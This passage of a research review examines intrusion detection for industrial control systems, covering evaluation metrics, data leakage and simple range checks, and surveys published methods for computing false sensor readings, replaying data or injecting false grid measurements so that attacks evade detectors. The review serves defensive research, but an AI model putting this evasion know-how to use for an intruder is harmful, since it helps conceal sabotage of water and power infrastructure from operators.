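Until recently, most of the evidence that the new metrics resist random scores came from the people who proposed them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested them independently on 250 time series with one anomaly each. He compared detectors with no skill, such as random noise or a single spike at a random place, with the best of six real detectors. He also varied the number of random attempts from which the best was reported. Neural network training starts from random numbers, so a researcher can likewise train a network ten times and publish the best run. The table gives the share of series on which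 the best random attempt reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (rewards alarms close to an attack) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS, ROC version | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS, precision-recall version | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |

All the replacement metrics work reasonably well when the experimenter reports a single run. When the experimenter can pick the best of several runs, only PA%K and the metrics based on precision and recall still do. This is because a random detector's precision stays near the share of the data that is anomalous, so picking the best run raises it little, whereas its area under the ROC curve varies widely around 0.5.

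Lyu didn't test SWaT or WADI. Anomalies made up about 0.3% of a typical series in his main collection, compared with 12% of SWaT's attack file, so a random detector would have a higher baseline precision on SWaT. In one of his other collections, a random detector did score well on the precision-recall metrics after many attempts. His advice to report a single run or disclose the number of runs would still apply to SWaT.

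None of these metrics directly measures how long an operator would wait for an alarm. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports the delay for one SWaT attack, which manipulated water levels for more than eight minutes. The new detector raised its alarm after 43.5 seconds, while two neural networks took 88 and 112.5 seconds. Delay matters when a tank is filling, but one attack is not enough to rank detectors. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes uncertainty about which methods work best to flawed evaluation, and defines formal properties that a metric should have. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the existing metrics.

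### When the test leaks into the training

Even a sound metric overstates accuracy if test data leaks into training. The most direct leak comes from shuffling. Researchers often train a classifier on a random 80% of the labelled samples and test it on the other 20%. This works for unrelated photographs, but a tank level barely changes from one second to the next. In a random split, the chance that both neighbours of a test sample are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test samples have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data, usually with the same label. A classifier can score very well by memorising that neighbour, which it couldn't do in a running plant, where future data isn't available for training.

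Overlapping windows make the leak worse. In Kampourakis and colleagues' study, each window of 60 samples shares 30 with the next one. They don't state how they divided the windows between training and testing. If they shuffled them, many test windows would share half their readings with a training window, and the scores of about 0.85 would be too high. Splitting the recording at one point in time avoids nearly all of this overlap. The usual procedure on SWaT, training on the normal recording and testing on the attack recording, avoids it too.

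That procedure still leaves the alarm threshold to be chosen. Many studies report a "best F1", the highest score from a range of thresholds tried on the test data. Lyu describes this as standard practice. A plant operator can't choose a threshold this way, because it would take labelled data from future attacks. Erba and colleagues use the 99.5th percentile of the errors on training data, which requires only data from normal operation. The two methods could give very different scores on SWaT, where several instruments drift between the two recordings, because a threshold that fits the first week may produce false alarms throughout the second. The best F1 is better understood as an upper limit, which the detector would reach only if somebody guessed the best threshold.

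### Attacks that the classifier has never seen

Shuffling also puts the same types of attack in both the training data and the test data, which would be a problem even if neighbouring samples were unrelated. A high score therefore shows that the classifier recognises types of attack it was trained on. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) measured how well classifiers detect types of attack that weren't in the training data.

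The study used 274,628 network packets from a small gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the packets belonged to attacks, which were of 35 types in seven categories. The study trained three published classifiers: a random forest, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network. The first experiment left one category of attack out of the training data, tested the classifiers on that category, and repeated this for each category.

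Recall often fell sharply when Kus and colleagues left a category of attack out of training. The random forest's recall for packets in which an attacker changed the controller's parameters, such as its set point, fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. The neural network's recall for commands that changed the state of the pump or valve fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision hardly changed, and the classifiers raised no more false alarms than before.

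The random forest and the neural network did, however, detect nearly all of the attacks that used an abnormal function code (the field in a message that specifies the type of request), even though they had never seen that category. In the second experiment, Kus and colleagues trained the classifiers on one category at a time. Those trained only on reconnaissance attacks also recognised the abnormal function codes, because both categories contain codes that normal traffic never uses. Most of the apparent ability to generalise came from overlaps like this. Kus and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned signatures of particular attacks instead of how the plant normally behaves.

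Three of the attack types send random pressure values. Two of them send implausible values, such as 0 or a 32-digit number, and the classifiers detected these attacks without having trained on them. The third mostly sends values within the normal range, such as 7.52, and recall on it dropped sharply for all three classifiers unless they had trained on it. This matters for evasion because an attacker who wants to stay hidden will choose plausible values.

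The result doesn't carry over directly to most detectors on SWaT, which learn from normal operation alone and so have no known attacks to favour. Kus and colleagues note that such detectors generally have lower detection rates and more false alarms, which is perhaps why classifiers have better published results. The gas pipeline is also a very small process, with few relations between readings for a classifier to learn. Sobonski and Roedig (2024), in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, got somewhat more hopeful results with a simulated autoclave, a pressurised oven used in manufacturing. Their detectors didn't need large numbers of attack examples, and simple methods performed very well.

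### Four very simple checks

How much of a detector's score comes from its sophistication? Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, reviewed 70 published detectors that learn from normal operation, and found that 63% used neural networks. As far as they could tell, nobody had tried a plain range check on its own. They built four checks, each of which looks at one sensor or actuator at a time:

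- a range check, which raises an alarm when a value is too high or too low;
- a gradient check, which raises one when a value changes too fast;
- a steady-time check, which raises one when a value stays the same for too long or too short a time;
- a histogram check, which counts how often each value occurs in a window of time.

The last two checks apply only to variables with at most ten distinct values, which in practice are mostly actuators. Each check records the smallest and largest figures that occur in normal operation, then widens the interval by half its width on each side. If a tank level stays between 500 and 800 mm during training, the range check raises an alarm below 350 mm or above 950 mm.

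Wolsing and colleagues trained the checks on SWaT's recording of normal operation, leaving out the first 22 hours, and tested them on the attack recording. They compared the checks with three published detectors: a neural network that predicts the next readings (Seq2SeqNN), a model built from automata and probabilities (TABOR), and PASAD. TABOR's SWaT figures come from the TABOR paper.

| Detector | SWaT: attacks found | SWaT: false alarms | SWaT: F1 | WADI: attacks found | WADI: F1 |
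|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 64% | 9 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.52 |
| Gradient | 69% | 64 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Steady time | 39% | 4 | 0.81 | 43% | 0.44 |
| Histogram | 36% | 0 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.42 |
| All four together | 75% | 23 | 0.78 | 64% | 0.50 |
| Seq2SeqNN | 72% | 37 | 0.17 | 57% | 0.22 |
| TABOR | 67% | – | 0.82 | 29% | 0.27 |
| PASAD | 44% | 14 | 0.45 | 14% | 0.07 |

Together, the four simple checks found 27 of SWaT's 36 attacks. Wolsing and colleagues also collected the results of twelve complex detectors whose publications state which attacks they found. These detectors found between 13 and 32 attacks, with an average of 25. The best of them found more attacks than the simple checks, but the comparison doesn't include how many false alarms they raised.

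F1 can also be very misleading even without point adjustment. In the table, the gradient check found 25 attacks but has an F1 score of 0.01, while the steady-time check found 14 and scored 0.81. A sudden jump lasts only a second or two, so the gradient check flags only the start of an attack. The steady-time check keeps its alarm on for as long as an actuator is stuck, so SWaT's 10-hour attack raises its F1 score.

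The comparison is not entirely fair to the complex detectors. Wolsing and colleagues designed the checks partly from attack patterns they had noticed in public datasets, and they excluded seven of SWaT's 51 variables because these behaved differently in the test recording. Both steps drew on the test data. They also had to find settings for the complex detectors on the other datasets, and the original developers might have found better ones.

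Still, without any adjustment, the same checks found 86% of the attacks in HAI, compared with 70% for TABOR and 4% for each of the other two detectors. On a fourth dataset, from another water distribution testbed, the checks found only 22% of the attacks, and the complex detectors found even fewer. Some of the attacks in that dataset were network scans that left the process unchanged.

Later work mostly supports the finding. Sobonski and Roedig independently reached a similar conclusion on their autoclave. Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, also argues for lightweight detectors and lists weak evaluation and an unjustified preference for complex methods among the field's five main problems. He also found that combining several detectors can improve detection and reduce false alarms. The F1 scores on SWaT at the start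 of this section, 0.756 and 0.509, are no higher than the range check's, though the studies kept different variables.

A plant may still need more than the simple checks, which do well on SWaT because the attackers there seldom hid what they did and instead pushed values out of range or froze them for hours. An attacker who keeps each reading within its normal range and lets it change at a normal speed would easily pass the first two checks. Complex detectors are meant to catch readings that are plausible one by one but don't fit together, and SWaT has few attacks of that kind to test them on.

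### What a false positive rate means for the operators

At one sample a second, a false positive rate of 1% comes to 864 flagged seconds a day. The operator's workload depends on how those seconds are spread. If they are all isolated, an alarm goes off every 100 seconds on average. If they come in runs of a minute, there are about 14 alarms a day, and an operator who takes ten minutes to check each one spends nearly two and a half hours on them.

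A detector with a lower false-positive rate can still raise more false alarms. On SWaT, the gradient check's alarms covered 352 seconds outside the labelled attacks, or 0.09% of the normal data, but they included 64 separate false alarms. The four checks together covered 19,621 such seconds, or about 5%, with 23 false alarms, since overlapping alarms merge into one. Some of those seconds probably belong to periods when the plant was still recovering from an attack. An operator would surely prefer 23 long false alarms to 64 short ones, but would still find 23 a lot, since the recording lasts just over five days and that is about one every five hours.

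Precision is also far higher on a testbed than it would be in a plant, because attacks make up 12% of SWaT's attack file but a much smaller share of a plant's operating time. A detector with a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 0.89 on SWaT. In a plant that is under attack for one hour a year, the same detector would correctly flag 2,160 seconds and wrongly flag about 315,000, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged seconds would be part of an attack. Raising that to one in two would require a false positive rate of about 0.007%, or about six seconds of false alarms a day.

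All these alarm rates come from testbeds and simulations. None of the studies above tracked a detector for months in an operating plant, and public figures from utilities seem to be very scarce. The rates may well be higher in operating plants. SWaT's attack recording began right after its recording of normal operation, with the same equipment and in the same season, whereas Sobonski and Roedig found that changing environmental conditions were a significant challenge even for a simulated oven.

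## How are false readings computed to hide an attack?

Most attacks in the SWaT recording changed a reading or switched a pump without hiding the consequences. An attacker who wants to hide them can search for false readings that keep the detector's error low. Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups studied how to find such readings and tested them mainly by altering existing data from SWaT, WADI and BATADAL's simulated water network.

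### What the attacker has to solve

Suppose the supervisory system is about to receive n readings, x₁ to xₙ, that would reveal an attack. The attacker adds a change δᵢ to each reading. A reconstruction-based detector compares the falsified readings with its own reproduction of them, x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, so the attacker needs

ε(x + δ) = (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ − δᵢ)² ≤ θ

where θ is the alarm threshold. The change must be zero for every reading that the attacker can't alter, and the falsified readings must be physically possible. The attacker also has to compute them before the next reading is due, which on SWaT leaves one second. Erba and colleagues, who state the problem in roughly this form, note that the solution isn't unique. Any set of readings below the threshold will do.

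"Physically possible" is easiest to define when readings obey simple sums. Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *ConAML*, give the example of three meters on a branching power line. The current through the first must equal the sum of the other two, say 10 = 6 + 4 amperes. An attacker who raises the first reading by 2 amperes must therefore add 2 amperes to the others between them, or a routine plausibility check will reject the data. Constraints like this have the form Φx = c, where Φ and c describe the plant. The true readings already satisfy it, so the falsified ones do too if

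Φδ = 0

When one equation links three meters, the attacker can freely choose the changes to two readings, and the equation determines the third. An attacker who controls just one of the meters can change its reading only within the small mismatch that operators tolerate as measurement noise.

False readings could hide an attack on a power grid before anyone used machine learning to detect such attacks. An operator estimates the state of the grid, s, from measurements z = Hs + e, where H depends on the layout of the lines and e is the measurement error. The standard check for bad data calculates the distance from z to the nearest set of measurements the grid could produce. This distance is the length of Bz, where B = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ − I. Liu and colleagues showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows H can add false data a for which Ba = 0. Then B(z + a) = Bz, so the check gives the same result even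 though the estimated state is wrong.

Other researchers proposed neural networks to detect false data. Li and colleagues tested whether adding a further change v to the false data, with Bv = 0, could evade both the neural network and the older check. They simulated a standard test grid with 46 power flow measurements and trained a detector with an overall accuracy of 98.3%. A white-box attacker who could alter 10, 13 or 15 of the measurements reduced the detector's accuracy on false data to 0%, and each computation took less than a tenth of a second.

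Obeying the physics reduced the size of the change this attacker injected, which presumably made the operator's estimate less distorted. With ten flows, the size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) was 2,528, compared with 4,077 for an attacker who ignored the constraint.

### How this differs from altering an image

The basic methods come from research on image classifiers, where the attacker usually changes many pixels very slightly so that a person sees no difference. Changes to plant readings can be larger, because nobody in the control room has the true tank level for comparison. The attacker can replace a reading of 300 mm with 700 mm if the rest of the data fit.

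A person may still notice a large change that the detector misses, as Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*. How much this matters depends on the process, because conditions in a power grid, for example, can change too fast for anyone to react.

The main difficulty in computing a false reading is keeping it consistent with the rest of the plant's data. An attacker who alters an image typically knows every pixel and can change each one independently, but a false tank level has to agree with the pump's state, the flow through the pipes and the level a second earlier. Some of those readings may come from a site that the attacker can't reach or even observe. A change prepared in advance is also unlikely to work, because the state of the plant will have changed by the time it is used.

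The detector's output also differs from that of an image classifier, which produces a probability for each label. An attacker tries to lower the classifier's probability for the correct label. With a reconstruction-based detector, the attacker instead has to lower the error between the readings and the detector's reproduction of them, and each false reading changes both.

### Shifting a reading by a set amount

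Feng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, were among the first to train a neural network to produce false readings for a plant. Their attacker can't inspect the detector and wants to mislead the controller. The false readings should therefore differ from the true readings by a set amount without raising an alarm. When these two goals conflict, the method prioritizes avoiding an alarm.

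The attacker first listens to some of the plant's channels. One neural network then generates false readings, while another, a surrogate model of the detector, learns to tell them from real ones. Training continues until the surrogate can no longer tell them apart.

Feng and colleagues tested this on data from a laboratory gas pipeline, where the pressure normally ranges from 0 to about 40 units. The attacker tried to report a pressure 4 or 8 units too low. The false values were within 1 unit of this target more than 80% of the time and within 2 units more than 90% of the time. They also triggered fewer alarms than the real readings did, because the generator had learned to produce values with small residuals. Readings that fit the predictions better than real ones are odd, but the study used only a limit on the residual and a cumulative sum, and neither test detects residuals that are too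 small.

In a simulated attack on SWaT, the attacker shifted two water-chemistry readings by a tenth of their range so that a dosing pump would start at the wrong time. An attempt succeeded if the pump started before the detector raised an alarm. With the cumulative sum test tuned to one expected false alarm an hour, about 80% of 1,000 attempts succeeded when the attacker controlled only the two sensors, and about 90% succeeded when the attacker controlled every channel in that stage of the plant. Tuning the test to about one false alarm every three minutes reduced the success rate to around 20%, but would produce about 480 false alarms a day.

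The attacker in these simulations needed only a small shift, and the underlying data came from normal operation, so the simulations did not test hiding a large disruption already under way.

### Concealing a disruption already under way

Erba and colleagues studied that task with an attacker who disrupts the plant by other means and sends false readings only to the supervisory system and its detector, so the readings don't have to mislead a controller. The detector is the autoencoder with the 99.5th-percentile threshold. They simulated the BATADAL competition's attacks again without the organisers' concealment, and the detector had a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.90. On 82 readings from WADI, its recall was 0.68 and its precision 0.77. The false positive rate was 0.01 on both.

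The white-box attacker has a copy of the detector and can test false readings on it before sending them. The attacker starts with the reading that the detector reproduces worst and tries other values from that sensor's normal range, then moves on to other readings until the error falls below the threshold or the attempts run out.

The black-box attacker has only recordings of normal operation and uses them to train an autoencoder. The autoencoder takes readings from the disrupted plant and outputs similar readings that fit normal operation. This can work even if the attacker doesn't know the detector's settings, because the autoencoder and the detector have learned the same physical relations from the same plant. Li and colleagues object that a neural network learns such relations only approximately, so its output may break a strict physical constraint.

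The table shows the detector's recall when the attacker controls every reading.

| | No concealment | Replay | White-box search | Black-box autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

An attacker with this much control has little need for a neural network. Replaying readings from the same hour on an earlier day needed no computation and completely hid the attacks in BATADAL, because the replayed data were normal. On WADI, replay did as well as the white-box search and much better than the autoencoder.

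The white-box search is also slow. It took 0.60 seconds per time step on WADI, with a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds, so some steps probably took longer than the one second available. The autoencoder needed about 5 milliseconds.

These recalls are shares of attack time steps, so they don't show how many whole attacks went unnoticed. At a recall of 0.14, the detector still flags one attack step in seven. In BATADAL, it already missed 40% of the attack steps before anyone tried to conceal them.

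The black-box attacker doesn't need a long recording. With a random quarter of the normal data, the detector's recall was 0.16 on BATADAL and 0.24 on WADI. On WADI, recall was lower than with all the data, so the attack worked better with less. Erba and colleagues suggest that WADI is small and repetitive, and that the autoencoder generalised better from a smaller sample. They also tried the black-box method against other types of neural network and on the running WADI testbed.

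### When replay makes things worse

The results change when the attacker controls only some of the readings. The table shows selected recalls. For comparison, recall without concealment is 0.60 for BATADAL and 0.68 for WADI.

| Readings under the attacker's control | Replay | White-box search | Black-box autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, 35 of 43 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| BATADAL, 25 of 43 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
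| BATADAL, 4 of 43 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL, one controller | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, 70 of 82 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI, 30 of 82 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI, 4 of 82 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 readings raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94, so the attacks were easier to detect than if the attacker had hidden nothing. The replayed readings and many of the current ones are normal on their own, but they are inconsistent with each other. For example, a replayed tank level from three days ago may be rising while today's pump state and flow imply that it should fall. The detector has never learned such a combination, so it reproduces both the old and the current readings badly.

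An attack on one tank may disturb only a few readings at first, so replaying old values for 25 readings overwrites many that were still consistent with the rest. In both datasets, replay does worst when the attacker controls an intermediate number of readings, which mixes many old readings with many current ones.

Replaying only some of the readings is an unreliable way to hide an attack. Erba and colleagues conclude that it increases recall whenever the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings, but their own results are mixed. On WADI, recall fell from 0.68 to 0.55 when the attacker controlled 70 of 82 readings, and to 0.44 with four well-chosen ones. With one controller's readings, recall was 0.64, which the paper describes as an increase although it is slightly below the original 0.68. On BATADAL, replaying one controller's readings worked almost as well as either of the new methods.

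The two new methods never raised recall above its original level. On WADI, the white-box search cut recall to 0.12 by changing only four readings. But the researchers chose those four separately for each attack, after finding which readings an unconstrained attacker changed most often. A real intruder can change only the readings that the compromised device handles, so the rows for one controller are more realistic.

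In those rows, the attacker can still observe the whole plant. When the black-box attacker could observe only the compromised controller's readings, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL instead of 0.34, and 0.45 on WADI instead of 0.36. This made concealment harder, but recall still fell by about a third.

### When the target moves

A detector that predicts the next reading poses another difficulty for the attacker, because each false reading affects later predictions. Suppose the detector predicts each tank level by adding 5 mm to the last reported one, and the true levels are 800, 801 and 802 mm. Both residuals (reported level minus predicted level) are −4 mm. If the attacker changes the second level to 805 mm, the first residual becomes zero, but the detector now predicts 810 mm for the third level, and the second residual becomes −8 mm. The attacker then has to change the third level as well, then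 the fourth, and so on.

Attacks on image classifiers calculate which direction of change will reduce the error and take a step that way. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) found that on SWaT the step also changes the readings that the detector is trying to predict, so the calculation is out of date as soon as the attacker acts on it. For one flow sensor, the calculated direction always increased the error, and the opposite direction would have reduced it. The attacker therefore has to check each step against the updated readings.

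An attacker with a copy of the predictor can avoid the problem on a single sensor by reporting whatever the detector predicts. In the example, the attacker would report 805, 810 and 815 mm, and every residual would be zero. This doesn't actively hide the attack's effects on other sensors, so Zizzo and colleagues often used it only as a starting point.

Their detector was a recurrent neural network with a cumulative-sum test for each variable. They left out SWaT's drifting chemical instruments and monitored either 12 sensors, or 26 variables including pumps and valves. The attacker had to keep the detector from raising any alarm during an entire attack, which is a stricter standard than lowering its recall. They counted 34 attacks instead of 36 because two pairs ran back to back and each pair counted as one.

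| | 12 sensors | 26 sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 | 29 |
| Of these, attacks hidden completely | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of variables falsified | 2.87 | 3.74 |

Attacks on the 12-sensor detector that triggered alarms on fewer than six sensors needed 1.4 false readings on average to hide, while the rest needed 5.63. In one attack, falsifying a single tank level removed the alarms on four sensors, including two flow meters in other parts of the plant. The detector used the tank level to predict those flows, so carefully chosen false levels moved its predictions closer to the abnormal flows the meters were reporting.

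Replay again required the attacker to falsify far more variables, 10.26 on average against the 26-variable detector, and it failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker could replay sensor readings but not actuator states, replay hid only two attacks, because the old sensor values did not match the current state of the pumps and valves.

These results depend on the attacker being able to predict how the plant will behave. The attacker can't change a false reading after sending it, and a value that causes no alarm now may make an alarm unavoidable a minute later. Zizzo and colleagues therefore gave the attacker the recording of the whole attack in advance, to stand in for a very good model of the process. The detector received the same recording with random sensor noise added. The attacker couldn't foresee only this noise, and it caused all three failures.

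A real attacker would have to forecast how a plant will behave while disrupting it, possibly in a state the plant had never been in. Without a forecast, an attacker could only choose the best false reading for the next time step. The attacker in the study also had time to prepare, since the false readings began up to 400 seconds before the physical attack.

It also matters that the false readings went only to the detector. Zizzo and colleagues mention that Kravchik and Shabtai looked for false readings that would both carry out SWaT's original attacks by misleading the controllers and evade the detector. They found no effective ones, even for an attacker with a copy of the detector and perfect knowledge of the future. Feng and colleagues had high success rates, but their attacker needed only a small shift in two readings. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that it is much harder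 for the same false data to do both jobs when the physical attack is large.

An attacker must also stop falsifying readings at some point, which can reveal the attack. In their earlier paper, Zizzo and colleagues hid an overflow of SWaT's first tank by falsifying only the reported states of its actuators. The error stayed below the alarm level during the attack, then rose sharply when the falsification ended and the reported states jumped back to their real values. The tank would already have overflowed by then, but the operators would know that something had happened.

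### Evading a predictor and a rule checker together

Many plants also have simple rules that engineers wrote by hand. Under one of SWaT's 23 rules, if the first tank's level is 500 mm or less, its inlet valve must be open 12 seconds later. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker could evade a neural network and these rules at the same time. The attacker knows the network completely but can only check whether given data pass the rules.

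The researchers altered each sensor value in the recordings by 1% or 10%, and in some runs also changed actuator states. The alterations were meant to hide attacks and to cause false alarms during normal operation. Altering sensor values by 10% and also changing actuator states reduced the network's accuracy from 89.40% to 28.84% on SWaT and from 71.36% to 32.23% on WADI.

The rules caught 88.12% of the altered data on SWaT. One rule, which requires two pumps in stage 4 to be on under certain conditions, accounted for 71% of those detections, while seven rules caught nothing. Jia and colleagues then let the attacker search for combinations of actuator states that would satisfy the rules. The altered data no longer violated any rule, but satisfying them made the attack somewhat weaker, with the network's accuracy at 39.56%. They couldn't repeat this test on WADI because it had no rule checker.

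However, accuracy is a poor measure of concealment because it combines missed attacks with false alarms. Precision and recall on SWaT give a different impression.

| SWaT data | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89.40% |
| Sensors altered by 1% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52.38% |
| Sensors altered by 10%, actuators changed | 0.12 | 0.84 | 28.84% |
| The same, adjusted to pass the rules | 0.14 | 0.76 | 39.56% |

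The alteration that reduced accuracy most did little to hide attacks, since recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. Instead, it caused so many false alarms that about seven in eight alarms were false. The 1% changes hid attacks much better. On WADI, the strongest alteration even raised recall, from 0.70 to 0.95. False alarms can still help an attacker, because operators may stop trusting the detector, but this is a different threat from hiding an attack.

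The accuracies for SWaT may not be comparable with each other either. Jia and colleagues relabelled the data after altering them, counting the plant as under attack when readings were outside their permitted range. If P is the precision, R the recall and A the accuracy, the share p of the data that counts as attack is

p = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

This gives a share of about 60% for the unaltered SWaT data and 11% for the strongest alteration. The fall in accuracy therefore probably reflects a change in the labels as well as in the detector's performance. On WADI the share falls less, from 39% to 34%.

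Jia and colleagues didn't investigate whether their altered readings could accompany an attack that breaks the plant. They place their attacker between the sensors and the controllers, so in a running plant the controllers would also receive the false values and respond to them. Recorded data can't show the effects of that response, and the altered readings might no longer match the plant's behavior once the controllers had responded.

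## Can crude false signals fool a detector?

Most of the attackers described so far needed a copy of the detector, a neural network of their own or a forecast of the plant's behavior. In their 2020 study, Erba and Tippenhauer tested how well an attacker could evade detection without any of these. Their attacker records normal operation, prepares a false signal in advance, and sends it to the detector while disrupting the process by other means. The attacker does not know the plant's physics or the detector's alarm threshold.

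No real plant would produce some of the signals, such as a tank level that jumps at random between readings. A detector that accepts such a level can't have learned how a tank fills, so the study tests what detectors have learned as much as what attackers can do.

### Three properties and three signals

The signals test the three regularities from the first section. In the state-space model, spatial consistency (agreement between sensors) corresponds to y(k) = C x(k), and temporal consistency (plausible change over time) corresponds to x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k). The third regularity is each sensor's usual statistics, such as its average and spread.

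A constant signal reports each sensor's average from the recording. It never jumps, but it has no spread, and the averages of different sensors may be inconsistent with each other. A random signal draws each value independently from a normal distribution with the sensor's average and standard deviation, so its statistics are right, but it jumps from step to step and doesn't follow the other sensors. Replaying every reading preserves the statistics, the continuity over time and the relationships between sensors, except at the start and end, where the signal switches between real and recorded values.

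Each miss therefore suggests which property a detector fails to check. Erba and Tippenhauer inserted the signals into the parts of existing recordings labeled as attacks and measured recall before and after.

| Detector | Data | No concealment | Constant | Random | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | one SWaT tank level | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rule-learning detector | 43 BATADAL variables | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
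| Autoregressive model | one BATADAL pressure | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | three simulated SWaT tank levels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

### Why PASAD accepts noise

PASAD treats the last 5,000 readings of a sensor, about 83 minutes on SWaT, as a single point in a space with 5,000 dimensions. It projects this point onto the ten directions that best capture the regular pattern in the training data. Windows from normal operation form a cluster there, and PASAD raises an alarm when a new window is too far from the cluster's centre:

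D = ‖Uᵀ(x − c)‖² > θ

Here x is the current window, c is the average training window, the columns of U are the ten directions, and θ is the threshold.

The entries of c are all close to the sensor's average, so a constant signal at that average falls almost exactly on the centre, although a working tank never produces one. Random noise also lands near the centre because the projection removes most of it. Noise with variance σ² adds about 10σ² to D, compared with 5,000σ² without the projection. Even noise with a standard deviation of 100 mm adds only about 100,000, and the threshold was 3,000,000. Erba and Tippenhauer conclude that PASAD had learned the distribution of the data and not the dynamics of the process.

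The threshold had to be read off a graph in the original publication because the text didn't state it. The fall in recall may also come largely from one attack. The constant and random signals brought the distance close to zero during a long attack that began at about 1 a.m. on 31 December, which appears to be the 10-hour filtration disruption that dominates SWaT's attack data. Some attacks remained visible at the beginning of the recording and after 1 January, probably because the plant was still disturbed when the false signal ended. An attacker could continue the signal until the plant had recovered.

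### Rules that never apply

Constant signals cut the recall of Feng and colleagues' rule-learning detector to 0.0005, even though its rules link pumps, valves and sensors, which should make it harder to fool. Some rules concern how much a reading changes between steps, and a constant reading satisfies them because readings often stay constant in normal operation. Other rules apply only after an event such as a valve opening. When every variable is constant there are no events, so the detector never checks those rules.

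Random signals failed because they also randomised the actuator states, which violated rules about pumps and valves. Erba and Tippenhauer then kept the sensor noise but reported actuator states that were either constant or nonexistent, and recall fell to 0.05. A rule that begins "whenever the pump is on" doesn't apply to a pump that is neither on nor off. A simple check for invalid states would catch the nonexistent ones.

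The detector also missed attacks when only a few of the variables were false. Recall was 0.44 with two constant readings, 0.37 with three and 0.01 with four, and it was almost the same with replay. By contrast, the autoencoders in the previous section often detected a partial replay more easily than an unconcealed attack. The learned rules evidently captured little of the agreement between sensors. However, the researchers again chose the readings to suit each attack, and the four readings could come from as many as three of the network's nine controllers.

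Erba and Tippenhauer got these results on a detector they rebuilt from Feng and colleagues' publication, because Feng and colleagues had not released their code and didn't supply all the settings. They could not reproduce the published results on SWaT or WADI and used BATADAL instead. A missing setting could explain the failure, so the original results may still be correct, but the rebuilt detector may have been weaker than the original.

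Feng and colleagues later released their code. In the doctoral thesis *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba (2023) reports a version with a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.95 on SWaT, but doesn't specify whose code it was. Replay reduced its recall to zero, and freezing all variables at their last values reduced it to 0.04. The weakness therefore also appears in a version that performs well on SWaT.

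### A predictor that learns to expect a constant

The autoregressive detector from Urbina and colleagues predicts a pressure from its last 20 values and adds up the residuals in a cumulative sum. After 20 readings at the average, it predicts roughly the average again, so the residuals are close to zero and the cumulative sum falls to zero.

Full-strength noise was as easy to detect as the original attacks, because the model cannot predict independent random values. Recall fell to 0.12 when the noise had 90% of the sensor's normal standard deviation, 0.05 at 80% and 0.005 at 50%. The residuals shrink in proportion to the noise, but the cumulative sum still subtracts the same allowance at each step, so a modest reduction in noise is enough to stop the total from building up.

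This detector was already weak, missing 72% of the attack data before anyone tried to conceal the attacks. It also used the simpler of Urbina and colleagues' two models, the one that had done worse against stealthy attackers.

### The detector that resisted

Only the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, withstood both constant and random signals. Chen and colleagues published it in 2018. They trained it on a simulator of SWaT and produced the abnormal examples by making small random changes to the controllers' programs. The classifier receives three tank levels and the same three levels 100 steps later, so it can check both whether the tanks agree and how their levels change over time.

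Erba and Tippenhauer removed these features to find out which mattered. Without the later readings, a constant signal at each sensor's median reduced recall from 1.00 to 0, although the classifier still detected one at the mean. When the classifier received only one tank's level at the two times, every signal evaded it almost completely. It therefore needed both the later readings and the readings from other sensors. A version trained only on normal data still detected all the constant and random signals, so abnormal examples were unnecessary for detecting them, but its false positive rate was 0.14 instead of 0.04.

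Replaying all three levels still reduced recall to zero. Recall was 0.77 when two were replayed and 0.96 when one was.

The classifier lost this resistance on real data. Erba adapted it to the SWaT recording, trained it on normal operation only, and found that it worked best with readings one second apart. Its recall was 0.63 without concealment and 0 with replayed readings, readings replayed in random order, or a frozen signal. A likely reason is that a tank level hardly changes in one second, so the later readings add almost no information about change over time. The data and the type of boundary may also have differed from the original, so the shorter interval may not fully explain the result.

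### Would an operator notice?

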